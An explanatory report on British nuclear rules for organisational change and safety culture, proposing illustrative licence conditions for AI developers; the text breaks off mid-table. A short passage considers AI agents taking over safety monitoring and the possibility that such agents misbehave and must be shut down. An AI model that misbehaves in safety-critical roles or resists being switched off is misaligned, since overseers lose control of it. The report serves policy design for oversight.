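The licensee starts from its activities rather than its organization chart and identifies every role that could affect nuclear safety, regardless of seniority. A maintenance technician may therefore be in the baseline while a senior manager with no influence on safety is not. The baseline also includes roles where a mistake might do no harm for years, such as writing a safety case. The licensee then works out how many people it needs for these roles, what they must know, and how many it has, allowing for leave, sickness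 and training. One person may hold several roles but should not both run an activity and oversee it. If someone is away for more than four weeks, the licensee should formally assess the risk.

ONR warns inspectors that a licensee might try to pass this test by describing its current staffing without showing that it is adequate. For a well-established site, ONR accepts a good operating record as evidence. ONR also warns that a licensee might show that every role has someone assigned to it when those people do not have time to do the work. A licensee that finds a gap should have temporary measures and a credible plan to close it, which might involve recruitment, redeployment or doing less work.

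### Understanding work the licensee buys in

Contractors do much of the work on a nuclear site, but ONR requires the licensee to understand that work well enough to remain an "intelligent customer". The licensee must know when it needs outside work, specify and supervise that work, and judge whether the result is good enough. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) uses the safety case as an example. A licensee may pay consultants to do the detailed analysis, and its own staff need not be able to repeat it. But they must be able to check the method and the data, challenge the conclusions, and lead the presentation of the argument to the regulator.

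ONR generally regards direct employment as the most secure source of this knowledge. It also accepts staff on loan from a parent company and contractors who work under the licensee's own training and management. If staff are on loan, the licensee has to ensure that the parent cannot recall them without arrangements to replace their knowledge. The licensee should also identify any essential task that depends on one specialist or one supplier, and plan for the loss of that specialist or supplier.

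According to ONR, decisions about contractors contributed directly to problems in building the reactors at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, to the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot, and to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. ONR chose these examples to support its rule, so they do not show how often contracting out is harmless. They do show that the operator remains responsible for the hazard even when a contractor does the work.

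### How a licensee classifies a change

Licensees usually sort organizational changes into four categories based on what could happen if they planned or carried out a change badly, ignoring any safeguards they intend to add. Otherwise, a manager confident in her own plan could rate a dangerous change as minor, and the plan would receive less scrutiny.

In ONR's illustrative scheme, Category 1 covers changes that could cause a major reduction in safety, such as the sale of the licensee or large-scale outsourcing of an important safety function. Category 2 covers changes that could cause a significant reduction, such as new shift patterns or large cuts to a safety team. Category 3 covers changes with minor effects, such as a team losing a few people, and Category 4 covers changes with little or no effect. If a change falls on the border between two categories, ONR expects the licensee to choose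 the more serious one.

A licensee can still get around the categories by dividing a large change into small ones, which ONR calls "salami slicing". Six proposals, each removing two people from the same department, might all look minor. Inspectors therefore check the licensee's register of changes for proposals that belong together, and the licensee should regularly review the cumulative effect of its changes. For a large program, it should write an overarching proposal that assesses the combined risk before it makes the individual changes.

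Small changes at the top of a company can also be serious. One of ONR's examples is a head of safety losing a seat on the board. The company keeps the same staff, but its directors no longer get independent safety advice from one of their own members.

### One change from proposal to decision

Suppose a licensee wants to cut the team that reviews safety cases at one site from twelve people to eight. The steps in this hypothetical example follow ONR's guidance.

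First, the manager who proposes the cut writes a screening assessment, assuming that the cut goes wrong and that errors in safety cases pass unnoticed as a result. The cut is a significant reduction in a team with a safety role, so it belongs in Category 2. Someone independent of the proposal checks the category, and the company enters the change in its register.

The company then assesses the risks in detail by comparing the eight remaining posts with the baseline. The assessment has to cover the months of transition as well as the final structure, since experienced reviewers may leave before the others have learned their work. ONR advises licensees to consult the staff concerned, who often know things about the job that aren't written down. The company might find that eight people could manage only if it first trained two of them in a second specialty and cleared a backlog of reviews. It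 would then have to do both before the cut took effect.

The company puts them into an implementation plan and chooses early warning indicators, such as overtime or a growing backlog. It may ask its nuclear safety committee for advice. A sufficiently senior person who understands the implications endorses the proposal, and the company sends it to ONR at least 20 working days before the planned start. If the plan involves redundancies, ONR expects to hear about it before the legal consultation with employees begins.

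ONR can then write that it does not intend to intervene, and the company may go ahead, sooner than planned if it wishes. If ONR instead writes that it wants to review the proposal, the company has to wait for its agreement. An inspector assesses the change and writes a report, and if ONR is satisfied, it issues a formal document permitting the change. A Category 1 change always needs ONR's agreement. Changes in Categories 3 and 4 normally go ahead without notice to ONR, though inspectors can sample them from the register and call one in for review.

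Once the cut is under way, senior managers watch the indicators and keep the cut reversible where possible. Afterward they check whether it achieved its purpose without harming safety, and update the baseline.

ONR's right to withhold agreement in this example is a "derived power", which the licensee writes into its own arrangements with ONR's agreement and which is not stated in Condition 36 itself. ONR describes such powers as having no formal legal basis. But Condition 36 obliges the licensee to implement its arrangements, so a company that went ahead without the agreement they require would arguably break the condition, and ONR could in any case direct it to halt. This system is flexible, but it depends heavily on the company classifying its changes honestly.

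### Leadership, management and safety culture

For judging the organization as a whole, ONR's inspectors use four of its Safety Assessment Principles, the framework it applies when it assesses safety cases:

- MS.1, on leadership, expects directors and managers to focus the organization on high standards of safety.
- MS.2 expects an organization capable of keeping its activities safe, which includes evaluating changes to itself.
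- MS.3 expects informed, objective and prudent decisions at every level, made through processes that recognize and resolve conflicts between safety and commercial or schedule pressure.
- MS.4 expects the organization to learn from its own experience and from that of others.

These principles guide ONR's judgment but are not license conditions, and the same is true of safety culture. None of the 36 standard conditions contains the word "culture". The closest is Condition 17, which requires management systems that give due priority to safety, but a company could have such systems on paper while its staff kept quiet about problems.

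ONR addresses safety culture through guidance for its inspectors. *LC 36* (2026), the guide for inspectors who check compliance with Condition 36, refers them to a separate safety culture guide, NS-INSP-GD-070. ONR also has an internal guide on methods for assessing culture, listed in its *Latest publications*. Even without these two guides, an inspection under Condition 36 includes questions about culture. Inspectors should ask people from the boardroom to the workforce how leaders respond when someone raises a doubt, and whether they put safety before production. They should also find out whether the board would delay a program if there were too few capable people and no fallback.

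The answers cannot themselves be a breach, since ONR describes the guidance as neither exhaustive nor mandatory. An inspector who learns that staff at a site have stopped reporting mistakes has to link this to a licence condition before ONR can enforce anything. She might show that the company is not implementing its arrangements for reporting incidents under Condition 7, or that too few people are left to investigate them. Requiring this link gives the licensee a specific failing to contest or correct, but it also means that ONR may notice a decline in culture well before it can prove a breach.

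ONR has so far kept culture out of the standard licence conditions. The Act does not seem to require this, since ONR may attach any condition it considers desirable for safety, and that could presumably include one on culture. Leaving culture out lets ONR ask about it widely without having to define it in law.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Review

In January 2025 the Prime Minister commissioned a taskforce under the economist John Fingleton to review nuclear regulation. Its report that November made 47 recommendations. According to the ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), the report found that Britain had a strong safety culture but a system that was "fragmented, slow, and overly cautious". The Chancellor accepted all the recommendations in principle at the Budget. In March 2026 the government published its full response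 and promised to implement them by the end of 2027, if Parliament has time for the legislation.

The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) sets out several changes that affect licensing. A new Nuclear Commission would settle matters on which regulators disagree. Until it exists, ONR is to act as lead regulator and single point of contact on major projects. Safety cases should become short, practical documents that licensees write and understand themselves, rather than long ones that consultants produce to satisfy the regulator. License conditions would no longer apply to facilities and activities for which they are irrelevant. ONR would gain a duty to consider economic growth, climate and national security, and it would merge with the separate regulator for defence nuclear safety.

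The government also wants to change the sector's culture, which it criticizes for excessive caution, attachment to procedure and an unwillingness to challenge. This is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint. It is encouraging the boards of regulators and companies to track indicators of culture and commission regular independent assessments, but neither is a license condition. People can therefore use "culture" to argue for more caution or for less, depending on who is assessing it.

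Much of the program was still unfinished in the summer of 2026. ONR's *Comprehensive changes made to nuclear licensing regime guidance* (2026) describes the seventh revision of its licensing guide, published in April, as the most comprehensive update in five years. ONR had also begun to revise its technical guides and to work with other regulators on the lead-regulator model. In August, 39 Essex Chambers judged that none of ONR's changes so far amounted to a "radical reset" of site licensing, and it was still unclear how far the new Commission would take over ONR's functions.

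The changes to guidance may matter most for how ONR regulates organizations. The government intends to cut back regulatory guidance that goes beyond enforcing companies' legal duties. Condition 36 could stay unchanged while inspectors lost some of the guidance they now use to ask about leadership and culture. ONR consulted on new Safety Assessment Principles until September 18 and planned to publish the final version in December 2026.

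## Writing organizational conditions for an AI developer

Condition 36 would need only a few wording changes to apply to an AI company. If it referred to a developer's most capable models instead of a licensed site, its first paragraph would require the developer to keep enough money and staff to run them safely. The harder tasks are deciding how much detail the licensing body should fix itself and finding where the text relies on facts about nuclear sites that aren't true of AI companies. The conditions quoted below illustrate what a licensing body might write, and no government has adopted them.

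### A rule, a goal or a hybrid

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of writing a safety requirement. A principle states an aim, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, and leaves the developer to work out how to achieve it. A rule prescribes or forbids a particular act, such as training a model by a named method. Most requirements fall between the two, and a regulator can choose a different degree of detail for each. Here are three drafts of the same staffing duty.

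| Draft | Illustrative wording | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rule | "The licensee shall employ at least 100 people in model evaluation, security and monitoring." | An inspector can count them | Too many for one firm and too few for another; new job titles can satisfy it |
| Goal | "The licensee shall have enough competent people to control the hazards of its models." | Fits any firm and survives technical change | Firm and inspector can disagree endlessly about "enough" |
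| Hybrid | The goal above, plus: "It shall record how many people it needs and why, and shall report any gap within five working days." | The firm does the reasoning, and the inspector has dated facts to check | The firm may record too low a number |

According to Schuett and colleagues, rules are cheaper to enforce and give companies more certainty, but companies may tick boxes or look for loopholes. Their example is Volkswagen, which cheated on diesel emissions tests. Principles last longer and leave room for new safety methods, but they cost more to enforce and regulators may apply them arbitrarily. They also shift some responsibility to the company, which can blur who is accountable.

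Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles under close oversight, urgently building up the regulator's expertise, and adding rules as good practice becomes clearer. They assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. A new authority with few specialists might be bad at both, and they accept that a more rule-heavy approach could be preferable if their assumptions fail. American nuclear regulation went the other way, starting with specific requirements and moving toward principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and industry had come to find them too burdensome. But the early nuclear regulators, unlike AI regulators, knew more than the companies did, because the US military had developed the technology first.

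These considerations favor the hybrid. The condition should set whatever an official can check without AI expertise, such as deadlines, registers, notice periods and the power to halt a change, and the company should supply the reasoning. This draft has to be somewhat more rigid than the British condition, which leaves the notice period to the licensee's own arrangements. A new AI regulator would not have the decades of dealings with a small industry, or the industry's shared written guides, that ONR can rely on.

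### Four illustrative conditions

In these drafts, a covered model is any model capable enough to need a license. Safety-critical work is work that could contribute to serious harm, immediately or years later, if done badly. It includes testing, securing and monitoring models, approving their release, and reviewing the people who do this work.

*Resources and baseline*

> Illustration 1. The licensee shall at all times have enough competent people, money and computing capacity to control the hazards of its covered models. It shall keep a current baseline of the resources this requires, with reasons, and shall report within five working days any baseline post that has been empty for four weeks.

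The four weeks match ONR's threshold for a formal assessment of an absence. The British condition has no equivalent requirement for computing capacity, but safety teams often need the same chips that train the next model, and even a fully staffed evaluation team can do little without them.

ONR expects more than a name beside each post, and an inspector of an AI company could pick ten posts and ask each holder what she did last week. ONR does not expect a licensee to analyze every task in detail, and puts more weight on indicators such as backlogs, excessive hours and the quality of work. For an AI company, these might include unread security alerts, evaluations that finished after the launch they were meant to inform, and the computing time a safety team requested compared with what it received.

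As at nuclear sites, a company can most easily evade the condition by writing a baseline that fits its existing staff. The inspector should therefore begin with the list of tasks, and any cut to the baseline should count as an organizational change. A company might also give product engineers safety titles, which is another reason to ask people what they actually do.

*Control of organizational change*

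> Illustration 2. Before changing its structure, staff or resources in a way that could affect its control of covered models, the licensee shall assess the change, classify it by the harm it could cause if it went badly, and enter it in a register. It shall give 20 working days' notice of a change in either of the two highest categories, and shall not begin a change in the highest category without the licensing body's agreement. The licensing body may halt any change.

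The assessment and an independent check of the category should both come before anyone moves. An inspector could test this by comparing the register with the dates on which staff gained access to a product team's code. Splitting a large change into small ones is a known evasion, but late assessment is a more ordinary one. *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), the British nuclear industry's own guide from the Safety Directors Forum, reports that licensees still prepare many assessments after the change has happened, because senior managers don't understand why the process matters. If nuclear managers do this after years under Condition 36, AI managers will too. Temporary transfers should follow the same rule, since the Safety Directors Forum tells licensees to classify temporary changes as well.

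*Authorized decision-makers*

> Illustration 3. A person may approve the training, internal use or release of a covered model only if the licensee has authorized that person in writing and can show that the person is competent to judge the risk. While a covered model is running, someone with authority to stop it without asking permission shall be on duty. The licensee shall remove an authorized person whom the licensing body finds unfit.

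For each approval, the company should have a signed record of who decided and what evidence that person had seen. An inspector can easily test the authority to stop a model by arriving unannounced, asking the person on duty to halt a practice run, and timing how long it takes.

A company can evade this condition by letting an executive decide and having the authorized person sign afterward. Records of launches that the authorized person delayed or refused are some evidence that this isn't happening, although a careful company might have few. Whether staff can safely object is a separate question. A company can also evade the condition by calling a release a "preview" or a "pilot" and claiming it needs no approval, so the condition should define release by who gains access to the model.

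*Understanding of outsourced work*

> Illustration 4. The licensee remains responsible for safety-critical work that others do on its behalf. It shall keep enough staff who can specify that work, check it, and reject it if it is not good enough.

An inspector could take an evaluation by an outside firm and ask the employee who accepted it to explain the method and what it might have missed. She could also ask for an example of work the company sent back. A company trying to evade this requirement would probably name an "owner" who knows the contract's price and deadline but can't judge the results.

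A company could also count contractors as its own staff. ONR allows this in some cases, but the baseline must mark which posts contractors hold, so that the licensee can see what it would lose if they left. The licensee normally doesn't need to go through its change process when one qualified employee replaces another, but it does when the replacement is a contractor.

### Moving 40 of 120 safety posts

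In an invented example, a developer has 3,000 staff and 120 baseline posts. A product is behind schedule, and the chief executive wants to move 40 people from those posts to work on it within a month.

| Function | Baseline posts | Moving | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| Security | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Monitoring and incident response | 25 | 14 | 11 |
| Independent review | 20 | 6 | 14 |
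| Total | 120 | 40 | 80 |

The head of product enters four changes in the register, one for each team, and rates them all as minor because they affect just over 1 percent of the company's staff. The independent checker combines them, because they have the same purpose and deadline, and finds that together they would remove a third of the posts in the baseline. In the example scale of the Safety Directors Forum, large-scale downsizing of a function important to safety belongs in the highest category, and a change affecting a large group of staff belongs in the second. The combined change could fit either category, so the company has to treat it as the higher. It therefore needs the licensing body's agreement, and the notice period alone takes up about the whole month.

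The company then has to submit its evidence. Following the Safety Directors Forum's guide, it would describe the organization before and after the move, the options it considered, the posts affected, the risks and how it would reduce them, other changes under way, and how it could reverse the move. Describing the options would be awkward, because the company has 2,880 other employees and has to explain why it can't take the 40 from among them. Describing the other changes would also be awkward, because the new product will need testing and monitoring, which would add to the safety workload while the safety staff shrank.

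The inspector can calculate the monitoring team's staffing needs herself. If each person is available for 30 hours a week after leave, sickness and training, staffing one desk around the clock (168 hours a week) takes 5.6 people. The present team of 25 can staff four desks, but the remaining 11 could not quite staff two. Training those 11 more thoroughly would not make up for the shortage of people.

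Even when staffing numbers look adequate, departing staff take knowledge with them. The Safety Directors Forum cites Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia, where the company moved key expertise away from the plant without adequately considering the consequences, and a fatal fire and explosion followed.

On this evidence the licensing body should refuse the plan. It could agree to a smaller one that gives the chief executive 15 people instead of 40, and later than she wanted. Ten evaluators would move after the remaining team had run a full evaluation without their help, and five security staff could follow once the company had trained their replacements. Nobody would leave monitoring or independent review until recruits had filled the posts. At a hold point after three months, the licensing body would check overtime, backlogs and missed alerts before agreeing to anything more.

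However, refusal should not be automatic. If the company had withdrawn half its models and needed only two monitoring desks, some of the 120 posts might be surplus. It could then revise the baseline first and present a much stronger case.

The licensing body can refuse a transfer but can't stop people from resigning. The Safety Directors Forum accepts that a licensee may be unable to approve a change in advance when someone leaves at short notice. If the same 40 people left for a rival, the company would have to report the gaps under Illustration 1 and scale back its work until it had filled them, perhaps by postponing the launch.

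### Testing the draft on real changes

In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI described this as integrating the group more deeply into its wider research. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised computing power.

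The draft could not have kept Sutskever or Leike at OpenAI. It would have required OpenAI to assess the dissolution beforehand only if the baseline included the team. OpenAI could have argued that the team didn't belong there because it studied future systems and did not help control existing ones. But a nuclear baseline includes roles whose failures may cause harm only years later. The licensing body would have to settle this question when it first reviewed the baseline, because both sides have too much at stake by the time a team is closing. If the baseline had listed the promised computing power, the licensing body could have seen any shortfall well before May 2024. It might still have let OpenAI dissolve the team, since spreading specialists across a company can be a sensible way to organize safety work.

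Anthropic's 2026 policy change exposes a gap in the draft. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that eight of twelve developers' policies, including Anthropic's, contained conditions for halting development. A new version of Anthropic's policy took effect on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now do so only if it had a significant lead over competitors.

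No post moved and no budget shrank, so Illustration 2 would not have applied. Yet the change altered what the company would do at the moment of greatest danger. The twelve policies that METR compared all provide for their own revision, so a condition that merely told companies to follow their policies would let them rewrite the duty. The licensing body could use the British power of approval here:

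> Illustration 5. The licensee's arrangements shall state when it will stop training, using or offering a covered model. The licensing body may approve that statement, and the licensee shall not then alter it without the licensing body's agreement.

If every voluntary promise became binding, companies would make fewer of them. Illustration 5 therefore requires every licensee to have a stopping rule, so that a company gains nothing by never having made a promise. The requirement also partly addresses the worry that a company that stops alone lets a less careful one take the lead, because domestic rivals would need stopping rules too, though foreign rivals would not.

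The draft would also delay changes meant to make a company safer. Anthropic has more recently been transferring technical staff into safety work, with more than 100 people still to move, and under Illustration 2 a change this large would have to wait 20 working days. The nuclear industry would review such a change too, since the Safety Directors Forum's examples of significant changes include additions to core capability as well as reductions. New arrivals need training, which takes up experienced staff's time, and some may leave jobs that also matter for safety.

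An exception could let a company start adding safety staff on the day it notifies the licensing body and submit its assessment within ten working days. The company should also state whether the additions are permanent. If every addition automatically raised the baseline, managers would hesitate to lend people in an emergency, but if none did, the company could move 100 people back to product work a few months later without approval.

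### Where the nuclear analogy fails

A reactor stays in one place and has a design basis, the set of faults and accidents that its designers must show the reactor can withstand. Its operator can therefore work out how many people it needs and what they must know. An AI developer may train its models in several other companies' data centers, and developers have not agreed on what a model must withstand. The draft can deal with location by applying the conditions to the company wherever it works and treating a data center's security staff as outside suppliers under Illustration 4.

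The missing design basis is more serious. Developers choose their own thresholds for dangerous capability, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that a safety case must justify those thresholds as well as show that the developer kept to them. Their example sets the acceptable risk at less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. It also leaves a margin for a year of expected improvements in the model's abilities, after which the developer must write a new safety case. They offer these figures only as an illustration and say the methods are still at an early stage. A licensing body can use the margin without adopting the risk figure. The baseline would state which capabilities it assumes, and the company could not use a model that exceeded them until it had revised the baseline.

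AI companies also reorganize far more often than nuclear sites. ONR expects licensees to consolidate their baseline about once a year if they don't update it continuously. An AI company might have replaced most of its project teams by then. If it had to notify the licensing body of every move, officials would get more notices than they could handle and the company would start to evade the requirement. The draft should therefore set a minimum number of staff for each safety function, perhaps 35 people in evaluation. The company could move people freely above the minimum as long as it recorded the moves, but it would have to notify the licensing body of any plan to go below it. For building projects, ONR accepts a series of baselines, with hold points where the licensee confirms that it has the right people for the next phase. An AI developer could have one baseline for training, another for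 internal use and a third for release.

A reactor stays in one place, and a regulator can order it to shut down. An AI company's customers, however, may run copies of a model on their own computers, and if the company has published the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy. Nuclear licensees have to keep enough staff to decommission a plant after it closes, and an AI developer should likewise keep people who understand an old model for as long as customers use it. A company cannot reverse the decision to publish a model after release, so Illustration 3 should be strictest at that point and require the agreement of a second authorized person who does not report to the first.

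AI agents do a growing share of the work in AI companies, including safety work, and this causes the most trouble for conditions written about people. Suppose agents take over reading security logs from ten analysts. The baseline might show ten fewer posts and no loss of capability, perhaps correctly. But copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, so a hundred copies don't provide a hundred independent checks. A model update also replaces all the agents overnight, which no nuclear licensee would treat as a like-for-like replacement. If the agents began to misbehave and the company had to switch them off, it would lose its monitoring staff during an incident.

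The draft should treat AI agents much as it treats contractors, with some extra limits:

> Illustration 6. Illustration 4 applies to safety-critical work that AI systems do. The licensee shall classify any transfer of such work to an AI system, and any substantial change to that system, in one of the two highest categories. No AI system may hold an authorized role under Illustration 3. The licensee shall show by regular practice that its staff can keep covered models under control, or stop them, while its AI systems are switched off.

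The requirement in the last sentence would be expensive to meet, because the company would have to keep people trained in work they rarely do. A cheaper version would require staff only to be able to stop the models safely, not to keep them in service. Customers would lose access during an incident, but the company could employ fewer people.

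## Gathering and weighing evidence on leadership and management for safety

A developer that complied with conditions like these would have a baseline, a register of changes and a file of signed approvals. An inspector would still have to find out whether these records match how the company works. She should collect documents first, because they can help her decide whom to interview and what to ask, and because old emails, unlike interview answers, can't be rehearsed.

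The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, works in the same order. Its *Guidance for Conducting an Independent NRC Safety Culture Assessment* (April 2025) applies to plants whose performance has already fallen short. The assessment team reads root-cause investigations, a year of meeting minutes and up to five years of earlier culture assessments, and then plans interviews and observations around the weak points. An AI licensing body would want much of the same evidence even from companies with no visible problems, though new companies would lack some of it.

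### The paper trail

The inspector should start with organization charts and the baseline, because later sampling depends on knowing who works where. Job titles can mislead, so the inspector should compare them with payroll and code-access logs. NRC inspectors also ask for the history of layoffs, the reasons for them, and overtime trends for selected groups. An evaluation team that has filled every post but works until midnight before each launch probably has too few posts.

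Budgets show what managers will pay for, but an annual total can mislead. Suppose a safety team asks for 2,000 chips for three weeks and gets them at the lowest priority. Product jobs keep interrupting its work, and it finishes after the launch, yet the budget shows that it received everything it asked for. The log of the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, is better evidence because it records when each job started, stopped and was interrupted. Companies can also count ordinary product work as safety spending, so the inspector should read a sample of the projects behind the total.

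Executive pay terms show which results a company rewards. The NRC requests the basis for managers' pay and a sample of anonymized performance reviews, then checks whether the reviews balance safety and production as the company's own guidance requires. At an AI developer, the size of the share awards may matter more than the wording of the bonus plan. If a chief executive can earn a $1 million cash bonus, a fifth of it for safety, and receives $20 million in shares the same year, less than 1 percent of her pay depends on the safety target. A company can also set a safety target that it always meets. The inspector should ask for several years of payouts and look for anyone who lost pay over safety, or who earned a full bonus after delaying a launch.

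Board records are easy to polish because lawyers often edit the minutes. A board can "note" a risk report every quarter for two years without asking for any changes. The inspector can compare the minutes with the papers that directors received beforehand and with what the company did next. She can also ask one director, alone, to explain one decision. She should look for subjects that never reached the board. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japanese nuclear governance before Fukushima that described a "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" beneath formal compliance. If engineers had discussed a problem in their messages for months and no board paper mentioned it, the inspector would want to know who decided to leave it out.

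Kierans and colleagues also want companies to document how they trade risk against other goals, and why. The signed record of a release decision should therefore cover the objections and the reasons for going ahead as well as the evidence. Staff could write this record after the decision, so the inspector can check the time of the signature against the deployment log and read the version of the evaluation report that existed when the record was signed. If the final report came two days after the signature, the stated reasons can't have been based on it.

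Incident reports are harder to interpret, because a rise in reports may mean that more is going wrong or that staff have become more willing to speak. What happens after a report is clearer evidence. NRC inspectors take a sample of reports and compare when each event happened with when someone reported it. They check that the plant's promised corrective actions were timely and that somebody later tested whether they worked. They also read entries that managers cancelled or downgraded in the past two years, because a company under pressure to shorten its list would hide a serious incident there. These checks miss incidents that nobody entered. To find those, an inspector has to start from raw data, for example by picking ten alerts from the monitoring logs and checking how many reached the incident register.

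### Interviews, observation and surveys

The NRC considers individual interviews the best way to explore sensitive subjects, but it does not let inspectors rely on what one person says unless another source confirms it. It also tells them to disregard low morale or dislike of a manager unless this contributes significantly to weak safety, since a manager could otherwise fail the assessment just for being strict.

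Managers can coach staff before an interview, and coached people tend to repeat policy. Asking for an example helps, because an employee who has memorized the values statement still needs a real event to answer. In one of its sample questions, the NRC asks the interviewee to recall a decision made at the wrong level of the organization that led to a safety problem.

Focus groups, which the NRC runs for 90 to 120 minutes, cost less per person. But a few participants may dominate, others may go along with the group, and no one has full confidentiality. NRC inspectors choose participants at random, question any substitutes, and ask supervisors to leave groups meant for ordinary staff. Finding out whether employees can object without reprisal requires separate tests.

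Direct observation doesn't depend on what people remember or want to say. NRC assessors use checklists of no more than 15 items, such as whether anyone challenged the leader's assumptions or discussed when to abandon the job. They first watch several activities together and compare results so that they apply the checklist consistently. They plan to watch at least 25 activities in a week if observation is the main source for some aspect of culture, or about 15 if it supplements other methods. People behave better when a regulator is in the room, though, and may save awkward topics for later.

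Much of the discussion at AI developers happens in writing, which partly addresses the problem of staff behaving differently in front of an inspector. An inspector could sample messages from last quarter's launch channel and count how often managers mentioned deadlines and how often they mentioned risk, a comparison the NRC already suggests for meetings and emails. Managers would not have written those messages with an inspector in mind, but they might start to once the company learns that inspectors read them.

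Staff surveys reach everyone and keep respondents anonymous. The NRC reviews surveys that licensees commission rather than running its own, and warns that statistics can strongly influence managers and that a poor questionnaire produces misleading results. Its assessors ask whether the survey's developer tested the questions beforehand, whether any questions were leading, and whether supervisors were in the room when staff answered. A company could also inflate the score by tying managers' bonuses to it. The inspector can compare the score with the interviews and look at who didn't respond.

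### Whom to interview

An inspector who interviews 60 randomly chosen people at a company of 3,000 has a large chance of missing any given small team completely. For a team of 30, that chance is a little under 55 percent (2,940/3,000 × 2,939/2,999 × …, with one factor for each member). She would need about 285 interviews to have a 95 percent chance of reaching even one of the 30, and under the NRC's rule she could not rely on that one person's account without confirming it.

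The remedy is to stratify the sample by dividing the staff into groups and sampling each one separately. NRC assessors plan to interview about 20 percent of workers and supervisors in the groups closest to the problem and about 10 percent in other major groups. They also interview the head of every group and all the managers above them. The example developer from the previous section, with 120 baseline posts, illustrates how this affects a budget of 60 interviews.

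| Group | Staff | Expected interviews, picked at random | Interviews, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | 45 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Security | 30 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Monitoring and incident response | 25 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Independent review | 20 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Everyone else | 2,880 | 57.6 | 36 |

Interviewing nine evaluators is enough to detect a widespread problem. If 15 of the 45 had felt pressure to soften a result and would say so, there would be less than a 2 percent chance that none of them was among the nine. The remaining 36 interviews fall well short of the NRC's 10 percent, which would be 288 people. The inspector would have to use them for senior managers and the product teams that ask for releases, and would learn little about the rest of the company.

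She should also divide each group by rank. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* (2019) reports that managers almost always saw their organization's safety culture more favorably than the people doing the work, so a sample with a high share of managers would make a company's culture look better.

Inspectors should be careful when combining answers from a stratified sample. Suppose 12 of the 24 safety staff and 4 of the other 36 interviewees report that managers ignore warnings. That is 27 percent of the people interviewed, but about 13 percent of the company once the answers are weighted by group size. Neither average shows that half of the safety staff, who control the models, report this problem. The licensing body should report that figure separately.

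Confidentiality is difficult to protect in small groups, because a manager may be able to guess which of four reviewers complained. Interviewing all 20 would make guessing harder but require 16 more interviews.

### From an observation to a finding

The NRC sorts what its inspectors see by traits, which are patterns of thinking and behavior that it associates with a positive safety culture. Its policy statement has nine:

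- leaders' safety values and actions
- finding and resolving problems
- personal accountability
- work processes
- continuous learning
- an environment for raising concerns
- effective safety communication
- a respectful work environment
- a questioning attitude

The inspection procedure adds decision making to the nine traits. According to the NRC's *Trait Talk*, a series of leaflets for licensees, the agency did not develop the nine traits for inspection. Inspectors began using them after the industry asked for a single vocabulary for its own assessments and the regulator's. Participants in public workshops developed that vocabulary between 2011 and 2013, and Keefe, Frahm and colleagues (2014) published it in *Safety Culture Common Language*.

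Under the procedure, at least two assessors must independently examine every trait, using at least two methods. The NRC calls an insight valid if different methods agree and reliable if different people do. It is most concerned when senior managers act against any of the traits, or when one critical group or most groups show weakness in several. The team then reports the insight as a contributor to a failure in performance, for instance that weak decision making in operations contributed to degraded reactor safety.

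At plants under ordinary oversight, NRC inspectors examine safety culture through individual findings. As *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) described the system, an inspector who found a worker doing maintenance without an approved work order could tag the finding with an underlying cause, such as poor control of work. Four findings with the same tag within 12 months made a theme. The NRC raised a formal issue only if it was also dissatisfied with the plant's response to the theme.

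The International Atomic Energy Agency draws on documents, questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and observation. Under its 2016 guide to self-assessment, the team first describes the culture as staff experience it, and only then compares that description with the agency's account of a strong culture. An assessor who starts with a list of desirable traits may find examples of each and miss what is distinctive about the organization. In Britain, ONR bases its reviews of leadership and management on its four principles for leadership, capability, decisions and learning. These are broader than the American traits, so more depends on how well the inspector uses the evidence to justify the judgment.

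An AI inspector could combine the American and British approaches. Suppose she attends a launch meeting where nobody mentions what would make the company stop. One meeting proves little, so she and a colleague watch 14 more and hear stopping criteria in only three of the 15. Eleven of the 24 safety staff then describe test plans without any such criteria. She now has a consistent insight about decision making, from two methods and two people, which she can raise with the company even though she has not found a breach.

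Next she checks the release records and finds that one model stayed in use for nine days after it crossed the limit in the company's approved stopping rule. She records this as the finding, because it breaks a licence condition like Illustration 5, and lists the insight about decision making beside it as a probable cause. That insight affects the remedy, because withdrawing the model would not change how people make decisions at the next launch meeting. The company could contest the finding, for example with a written risk assessment that justified the nine days, and could contest the probable cause by showing that teams settle stopping criteria in a document before they meet.

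### Do culture measures predict safety?

This effort assumes that what inspectors call culture is related to accidents. Major nuclear accidents are too rare to test this directly, so researchers use smaller failures. Morrow and colleagues analyzed a 2010 survey of staff at 63 American nuclear sites, 97 percent of the total. Two of the three researchers worked for the NRC and the third for the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Of 6,333 people invited, 2,876 gave usable answers. They rated 110 statements from 1 to 7, on matters such as whether safety took priority over production at their plant. The researchers dropped 50 statements after reviewing the answers, then compared each site's average on the remaining 60 with 11 measures of its performance in the same year and the next.

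| Performance measure | Correlation with culture score, 2010 | Correlation with culture score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
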